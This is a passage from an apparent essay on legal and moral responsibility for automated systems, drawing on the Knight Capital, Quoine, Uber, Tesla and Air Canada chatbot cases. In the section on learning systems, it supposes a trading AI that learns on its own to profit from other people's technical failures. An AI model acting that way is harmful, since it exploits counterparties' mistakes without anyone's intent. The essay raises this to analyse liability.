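The first warning came at about 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders for early trading, and a Knight system began sending automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". By 9.30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The wording wasn't alarming, but on the morning of a launch, 97 messages about a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier should have prompted someone to ask why.

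At 9.30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring tool didn't display limits, raise alarms or block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large positions came from.

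Outsiders could see the problem too. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports that total volume on the New York exchange was 12% above the previous week's average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Exchange officials called Knight at about 9.35, according to a press report quoted on the technology site Slashdot, but Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to find the fault. They looked through eight sets of software, according to a Bloomberg story cited in IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu*.

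The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to guide its staff in such an incident. Knight left its technology team to look for the fault while the system kept trading. It was natural to suspect the new code, and the team removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well, and the losses grew. The exchange's volume peaked at 9:58 a.m., at six times the average. The failed repair may explain the peak, although the SEC didn't say when the team attempted it.

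The flood of orders ended by about 10.15. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), Knight disabled the faulty program, but according to the report on Slashdot, the exchange called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him, because such firms usually have a single command that halts everything. Knight's staff had the power and the time to disconnect their systems from the market, but they didn't know which one to disconnect, and disconnecting all of them meant halting a tenth of American share trading. Knight was also a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) points out that market makers have to stay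 open unless there is a major error. This was plainly a major error, but Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect, so they lacked the confidence to disconnect everything.

If Knight had told its staff to disconnect everything when the exchange called about trades they couldn't explain, and they had done so five minutes after the call, trading would have stopped at 9.40. That would have prevented more than three-quarters of the trades if they came at an even pace, and probably a larger share because the busiest minutes came later.

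A program that enforced the account's $2 million limit would have stopped SMARS almost at once, because Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over the 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million per second. Knight knew how to build something similar, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

### What Knight was penalised for

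The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker that can send orders straight to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

In the SEC's view, Knight failed on every point. It had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and none that could block orders based on a limit on the firm's total exposure. In its reviews, Knight mostly checked that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, though the SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error.

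Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first penalty under the rule, according to the SEC's announcement (2013), and was less than 3% of what the trades had cost. Knight's shares had already fallen from $10.33 to under $3, and the firm had needed a $400 million rescue to survive, Financial Advisor's *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* reported. The SEC charged only the firm, not the technician, the managers or the chief executive, Thomas Joyce. Joyce resigned in July 2013 after Knight merged with a rival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

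The SEC dated Knight's violation from 14 July 2011, more than a year before the accident. Knight would have been breaking the rule even if nothing had gone wrong on 1 August. So the main penalty was for how Knight had deployed its software, and the SEC didn't need to show that anybody chose the trades or could have predicted them. This supports the weak reading of the deployment argument, that somebody is responsible for something, without relying on an off-switch.

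A smaller part of the order comes closer to the strong reading. American brokers must mark short sales, sales of shares the seller doesn't own, and must normally arrange to borrow the shares first. Power Peg made many short sales without either step, and the SEC found that Knight had "willfully" broken these rules as well. In American securities law, "willfully" means only that the person with the duty "knows what he is doing", even if he doesn't know he is breaking a rule, so the finding doesn't require bad faith. Even this definition fits poorly, because nobody at Knight knew it was making the sales. The law can treat a program's acts as the firm's own, but the word "willfully" is poor evidence that anyone deserved blame for them.

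Knight's history offers better evidence of blame. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask more broadly whether it had enough controls against erroneous orders. A program that floods the market with wrong orders was a known type of failure, and the precautions were cheap, even if nobody could have been expected to predict the exact combination of a missed server, a reused flag and a broken counter. The technician deserves little blame, because anyone who copies files by hand will eventually miss one. The managers who let SMARS run without a second check or an automatic limit deserve much more, but, as with the Patriots, nobody officially identified them.

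### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98% of the market making on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it lost its source of prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no error message because someone had disabled the notifications. Over the next six days, the list of orders on the exchange gradually shrank.

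B2C2, an English company, also traded on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written nearly all of its trading software. The software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a market price of about 0.04.

On the night of 19 April, the shortage of orders caused Quoine's system to wrongly classify two customers who had borrowed ether as no longer able to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the usual rate, for 3,092 bitcoin. One of the customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

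Boonen e-mailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued because filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms. B2C2 won at trial, and four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that Quoine had broken its contract (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020).

### Whose mind to look into

The judges readily found that the programs had made contracts. The two sides had chosen to trade through software, and the majority held that they were bound when one program accepted the other's offer, even though neither side knew that there would be a trade or what its terms would be. Both sides were willing to accept whatever the programs did, at least within their programmed limits. The deployment argument works well for deciding whether a trade binds the company whose program made it, because deploying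 the program is like setting up a vending machine, where the owner agrees in advance to sell to whoever puts in the money.

But a contract can fail if one side took advantage of the other's mistake. In Singapore, the contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term. If that side should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if it also behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that the buyers had mistakenly believed they were paying something near the market price. The court then had to decide what B2C2 knew at the time of the trades, even though nobody at B2C2 was aware of them then.

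The trial judge thought that, for a robot or a trading program, the relevant intention was the programmer's, because the programmer caused it to work as it did. He contrasted this with a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and turns it on. The appeal majority agreed because B2C2's program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so a court could work backwards from the trades to the programmer's choices.

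The majority added that a court should consider what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise someone could discover the other side's mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and plead that he had known nothing when he wrote the code. Failing to switch a program off can therefore count against the person who could have done so, but only if he knew about the mistake.

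The majority mainly asked whether Boonen, when he set the price, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They answered no to both questions. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in strange market conditions, and he had already cut it from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. To foresee what happened, he would have had to predict a "perfect storm" that began with someone else's passwords. The majority also held that the buyers had wrongly assumed Quoine's exchange would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

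Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented and would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He objected that the majority's approach made it almost impossible to prove a mistake, since Boonen would have had to know in advance that *every* trade at ten bitcoin must be an error. Mance would have asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these trades in that night's market conditions. Such a trader would obviously have seen a mistake, and Boonen's e-mail showed that he saw it himself as soon as he looked. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and people who use them don't agree to be bound no matter how the computers malfunction.

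The majority answered such arguments by saying that the parties had chosen to trade without anyone reviewing a deal before it became final, and that a court shouldn't add a review for them. This has some force, because B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and other people need to know that such sales will stand. Mance answered that a court can refuse to cancel a trade when that would harm an innocent third party. His view seems better where the error is obvious and the money can easily be returned. It is also fair to B2C2, because taking back a windfall doesn't punish it.

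### When the programmer can't predict the program

The majority tied their method to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own". But determinism isn't quite the right dividing line, because engineers can make a neural network deterministic in the court's sense, with the same input always giving the same output, and still have no idea what price it will quote tomorrow. Boonen didn't foresee his program's trades either, but the court could use his state of mind because a person had picked the number 10 and could explain why.

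Suppose instead that B2C2 had used a system that learns by trial and error. The system might learn that asking ten bitcoin for an ether when there are few other orders usually loses nothing and occasionally makes a very large profit. It would then be profiting from other people's technical failures, although no person had considered the idea. If a court asked whether the programmer had meant to exploit a mistake, the answer would be no and the company would keep the money, so the company would be better protected the less its programmers understood the system.

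On the assumption that the buyer's mistake is of a kind the law recognises, the two approaches compare like this:

| Situation | Majority | Mance |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer chose the price to catch other people's errors | The trade can be cancelled | The trade can be cancelled |
| The programmer chose it as a safeguard, then learned of the breakdown and left the program running to profit from it | The trade can be cancelled | The trade can be cancelled |
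| The programmer chose it as a safeguard and knew nothing until morning | The trade stands | The trade can be cancelled if the error is obvious |
| A learning system arrived at the price, and nobody at the company knew | The trade probably stands | The trade can be cancelled if the error is obvious |

The majority's own reasoning can partly fix its approach. The majority said that programmers don't have to foresee the specific mistake, only to know about that type of mistake. It also counted the knowledge of whoever is running the program. A company knows enough about the type if it has seen its system profit from broken markets in tests, or finds several such windfalls in its first month's accounts. This shifts the focus from the programmer to the deployer, which is sensible for AI agents. Boonen was both programmer and deployer, but a shop that rents an agent doesn't know what the developer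 knows about it, and the developer may not know what the shop is using it for.

The repair doesn't cover a company that never monitors its program. For the period after Boonen wrote the program, the majority considered only what B2C2 had actually learned. B2C2 might have lost if a night clerk had noticed the breakdown and let the program keep running in order to profit, but it had no night clerk and won. This gives companies a reason not to look, as the Yugoslav tribunal's rule did for commanders. A duty to monitor, like the duties in the market access rule, would remove that incentive.

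Mance's test works better for learning systems because it doesn't depend on what anyone at the company was thinking. Any trader can see that something has broken when the price is 250 times the market price. The test would be much harder to apply if a system whose strategy nobody can explain traded at 20% above the market, because a reasonable trader might not be able to tell an error from a clever bet.

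His test also can't establish blame. Boonen would have recognised the error if he had been watching, which is a good reason to make B2C2 return the bitcoin. But it justifies blaming him for what his program did overnight only if he should have been watching or should have given the program a safer price.

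## The test driver in the 2018 Uber death

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to watch the car and take over from the software if needed, whereas nobody at B2C2 was expected to watch its program overnight. Vasquez was a human on the loop and could stop the car with the brake pedal. She was looking down in the seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Her case is about blame and criminal liability. Two later attempts to divide responsibility between drivers and companies, a British statute and an American jury verdict, also concern who should pay.

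### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and driving software. At 9:58 p.m. the car was doing about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, as Herzberg pushed her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

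| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
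| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car was doing 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

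The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, and with it the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that might not have helped, because Uber hadn't programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay applied when only very hard braking could prevent a collision. It gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the software could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, it would only sound an alarm and slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard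 just to make a collision less severe. By a rough calculation, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact could have cut the car's speed by more than half.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed, but in a separate test on a closed course, the standard car also either missed a dummy or slowed down a lot.

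### Enough time for someone who was looking

Vasquez had a working off-switch and the authority to use it. She could take control at any moment by braking or steering, and stopping was obviously safer than hitting someone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The estimate is uncertain mostly because the car was still coming out of a curve when its sensors first detected Herzberg, and drivers on a curve don't usually look so far to the side.

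Two to four seconds is not much time to take over from automation. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to do this. The average was a little under 3 seconds, but the results ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20, and people who were holding a device or looking at something else were slower. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, typically about 4.5, or about 6 if they had been reading.

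Most such studies start timing when the car asks the driver to take over. Uber's car sounded its alarm a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to do anything useful. So the off-switch was effective only for a driver who was already watching the road with her foot over the brake, as Uber's procedures required. Such a driver would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg, even without stopping the car. In Volvo's simulations, braking that began only 1.4 seconds before impact usually slowed the car enough for Herzberg to walk clear.

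The camera facing Vasquez recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. According to the streaming company's records, her phone was playing a television show for the whole trip.

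She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log contains no sign of it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, reading a messaging program that Uber employees used. That would make her conduct a bit more sympathetic but still unsafe, and Uber banned drivers from using phones at all.

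Vasquez looked up too late to prevent the crash, so the blame has to come from her earlier choices. Tracing the blame back to those choices works well here, because she chose to start the show and, much later, to look down, and she could easily have left the phone in her bag. She also had good reason to expect a jaywalker, since Uber had trained its drivers with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and drivers told the NTSB they routinely met jaywalkers.

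### What Uber had reason to expect

So did Uber. It trained its drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. It then tested software that couldn't anticipate those people, on a city route its cars had driven about 50,000 times.

Uber also had reason to expect that a driver would use a phone while driving. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. It caught that many even though managers seldom checked recordings from the driver-facing cameras, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. They apparently never checked any recordings of Vasquez.

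Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away about a ninth of the time, so removing one triples the time when nobody is watching. The real difference may have been larger, because a driver is less likely to watch television with a colleague in the car.

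The test driver was Uber's main protection against a crash its software couldn't handle, but people are known to be bad at monitoring a machine that is usually right, as the Patriot crews were. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place", and blame doesn't require more foresight than that.

Precautions were available too. Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with two people in each car and a camera system that alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, and updated the software to account for jaywalkers. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car braked more than 4 seconds before the moment of the original impact and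 didn't hit anyone. Uber couldn't have had all of this in March 2018, and it now tested at no more than 25 mph, which makes crashes easier to avoid. But it could have kept the second person and watched its own recordings.

The managers who made these decisions had control over the risk and good reason to know about it. Under the ordinary conditions for blame, they, like Vasquez, are to blame for Herzberg's death. Their blame has little to do with Uber's choice to put the car on the road, since testing with two attentive people and working brakes might have been reasonable.

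### One defendant

The county prosecutor's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the prosecutor there, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Her finding removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Phoenix and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

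In 2020 the Phoenix prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023.

| | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Guilty of endangerment, with three years' supervised probation | No charge |
| Herzberg's family | | Settled soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported |
| NTSB's findings | Her failure to watch the road was the probable cause | Poor risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers contributed |
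| Other consequences | Suspended, then laid off | Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state |

At the hearing, Vasquez's lawyer rightly said that once Uber had put her in the car alone, it was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered, also rightly, that she'd had "one job and one job only".

The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" is a less official division of blame than it sounds, because the agency doesn't assign fault and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's conduct as a factor, since she was crossing illegally and had a large amount of methamphetamine in her blood. That does little to excuse Vasquez or Uber, because both were supposed to be ready for people who cross where they shouldn't.

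Endangerment fits what Vasquez did better than homicide. In Arizona it means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so she admitted to taking a risk. But Uber's managers also took a risk with other people's lives, for longer and with more information. There may be good legal reasons for treating them differently. Arizona had almost no rules for testing self-driving cars, so Uber hadn't clearly broken any, and it is hard to prove that a company was criminally negligent when several managers each made part of the decision. Polk didn't say whether she was relying on either point.

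### The crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes human operators who take the blame when a complex system fails, though they had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and ran it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and they were relying on a misleading gauge on another tank. Newspapers blamed human error and mentioned the control room's design only at the end of the story, if at all.

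Elish doesn't think every operator ends up as a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had given none. The accidents didn't become public for nearly two years, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone in the first days after a spectacular accident, when a person was at the controls and nobody yet knows what the software did. The Tempe crash was such an accident. Within days, police had released a video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief had said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" but that Vasquez might face charges.

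The obvious reply is that Vasquez deserved blame. The reactor operators were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas she had largely stopped doing hers. Attention always drifts, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, but that doesn't explain her decision to start a television show. She couldn't control how the software classified Herzberg, but she had complete control of her phone and, until the last second or two, of the brakes.

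I think the reply defeats half of Elish's idea as applied to this case, because Vasquez did not take the blame for something outside her control. But she was the only person prosecuted. Even if she deserved all the blame she got, the attention on her made it easier to overlook the blame deserved by the people who had removed the second driver and ignored the recordings.

With a small change to the facts, prosecuting Vasquez would have made her a crumple zone in the full sense. Uber required its drivers to record unusual events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. If Vasquez had spent those few seconds recording a stopped school bus, as instructed, and had looked up one second before impact, Herzberg would have died in the same way, and "someone could have switched it off" would have sounded just as convincing.

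### Whom people blame

Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents, but psychologists have tested whether people are inclined to blame the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave people stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Both made mistakes in Tempe, where the software failed to brake and the human failed to step in. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient towards the makers of such cars.

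*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants were told about a two-member team at a bank that had done something wrong with loan applications, such as discriminating against customers. One member was a human employee, and the other was either a human or an AI system. Nothing in the story indicated which of the two was at fault. Participants then used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between them.

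| Experiment | Whose share | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Their own | 41 | 48 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another employee's | 51 | 65 |
| 2, minor harm | Another employee's | 54 | 65 |
| 3 (296 people) | Their own | 48 | 59 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee's | 55 | 64 |
| 4 | Their own | 45 | 56 |

People gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI, even when they were that human. Participants also thought the AI had less autonomy than a human teammate would, and in the second experiment this belief accounted for a bit under half of the effect.

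The study asked about imaginary loans rather than deaths, and the researchers didn't register their predictions in advance. The slider is a bigger problem, because participants had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the employee and the AI. Anyone who thinks an AI can't be responsible has to move the slider towards the employee, though they might have preferred to blame the bank that bought the system or the firm that built it. Still, people could also overlook others who may be responsible after a real accident, because the video shows the operator but not the manager who cancelled the second driver.

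### The user in charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance when the person in the driving seat is responsible. If the government has authorised a car's self-driving feature and the feature is on, that person is a "user-in-charge", who generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, including for dangerous driving or speeding. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the car signals the user to take over, it has to allow enough time, and the immunity ends when that time runs out.

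Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must keep the car safe and legal on the road. A regulator can fine it, order it to fix the car or withdraw the authorisation. A company that hides safety information from the regulator or gives it false information commits a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies as a result. The immunity covers only criminal law. Under an Act of 2018, the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car can claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Ministers plan to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

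The Act would not have protected Vasquez. A car counts as self-driving under the Act only if it can travel safely without someone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately, and her car needed someone to do that. In Britain she would have had the same duties as any other driver.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, because the company must either tell people to watch, in which case the car isn't self-driving, or take responsibility for the driving. It can't sell a car as self-driving and then hand control back a fifth of a second before a crash. The takeover studies suggest that the handover will be the hard part, since a warning long enough for the average driver will be too short for many. The Act also doesn't protect people whose job or car still requires them to watch. For now, that includes most drivers who use automation and nearly everyone whose employer has told them to monitor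 an AI agent.

### A third of the fault

George McGee was one of those drivers. On 25 April 2019 he was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

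McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who also sued Tesla, arguing that it had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

Tesla's third of the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors thought the driver was twice as much at fault as the company, but they also thought the company deserved punishment. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who shares Awad and colleagues' worry about juries, at least when the jury has heard weeks of evidence about the company's decisions.

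The percentages are a good way to divide a bill, where the shares have to add up to 100%, but they are a poor measure of blame for the same reason the slider is.

The verdict against Tesla, which rests on product liability law, could still be overturned. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business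 lobby that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

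## Air Canada's chatbot and the law of civil liability

Tesla disputes how much it should pay for a crash. In a much smaller case, Air Canada denied that it was liable at all for what its chatbot told a customer. Both are civil cases, so the responsibility at issue is liability.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but offered only a $200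 coupon, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Taken literally, that would have excused the mistakes of its human staff too. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) says the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, supplied that phrase when he spelled out what the airline's argument implied. He called it "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

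Business Law Today takes the case as a reminder that companies "remain liable for the actions of their AI tools". That is too broad. Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it told Moffatt was untrue or misleading.
3. It was negligent in saying so.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
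5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

If deployers always had to pay, the third element, a lack of reasonable care, would have been unnecessary. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he had almost no evidence about this because the airline didn't say what kind of chatbot it was. An airline that presented results from a year of careful testing might have won, even if its chatbot had given the same wrong answer.

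The ruling is also a weak precedent, because neither side had a lawyer and the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal scholars that the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right. Nobody in the case asked who could have switched the chatbot off.

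### "Users can check for themselves"

Air Canada's better argument was that the right answer was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court rejected a similar defence from Google and held it liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results, even though users can check for themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

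This defence applies the deployment argument to the customer, who chose to use the chatbot and could have ignored it. Burgess (2026) defends a general version in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the power of choice in a chain of services lies furthest downstream, with the recipient, who can always refuse the service. He makes an agent's owner responsible for the agent but gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain. But Moffatt had no reason to refuse the chatbot's advice, although he was free to. Without a warning sign, a customer's freedom to refuse is as poor a ground for responsibility as a deployer's.

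The defence also makes every customer a human in the loop who must check the chatbot's answers, a job that Bainbridge called impossible. People use a summary because they don't want to read the sources, and someone who must read the sources anyway gains nothing from it. Some users can still be expected to check. A lawyer who files a brief full of cases invented by a chatbot has no excuse, since lawyers know that chatbots invent cases and have the means and the duty to look them up.

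The defence that users should check a summary doesn't work when the summary harms someone else. Google's AI wrongly identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. MacIsaac can't make strangers check what they read about him. Schneier calculates that an error rate of about 10% over 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. This figure is too high because it assumes a summary for every search, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than users could catch.

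### Negligence and the price of care

Negligence will probably be the usual claim against a deployer. The claimant must show that the deployer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable type of harm. The foreseeability test is similar to the knowledge condition for blame.

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a case about an absent supervisor. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the bargee, whose job was to look after it, was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that an owner should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

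B < P × L

Hand held that the barge's owner should have had the bargee aboard during working hours.

Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year about refunds and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and each wrong answer costs a customer $300. Customers' expected loss is 200 × $300, or $60,000 a year. The airline considers making the chatbot quote from its refund policy. It could then also add some form of human supervision.

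| Precaution | Yearly cost | Wrong answers prevented | Loss prevented | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the chatbot quote the policy | $15,000 | 160 of 200 | $48,000 | Yes |
| Then pay someone to watch it, with an off-switch | $50,000 | 10 of the other 40 | $3,000 | No |
| Or have a person approve every answer | $400,000 | All of the other 40 | $12,000 | No |

So a careful airline would run this chatbot without a human supervisor ready to switch it off. Suppose the agent could also delete bookings, and this created a 1% chance each year of a $10 million disaster. The expected annual loss would rise by $100,000. Under Hand's formula, the $50,000 supervisor would then be worth paying for only if she had at least about an even chance of stopping the disaster in time.

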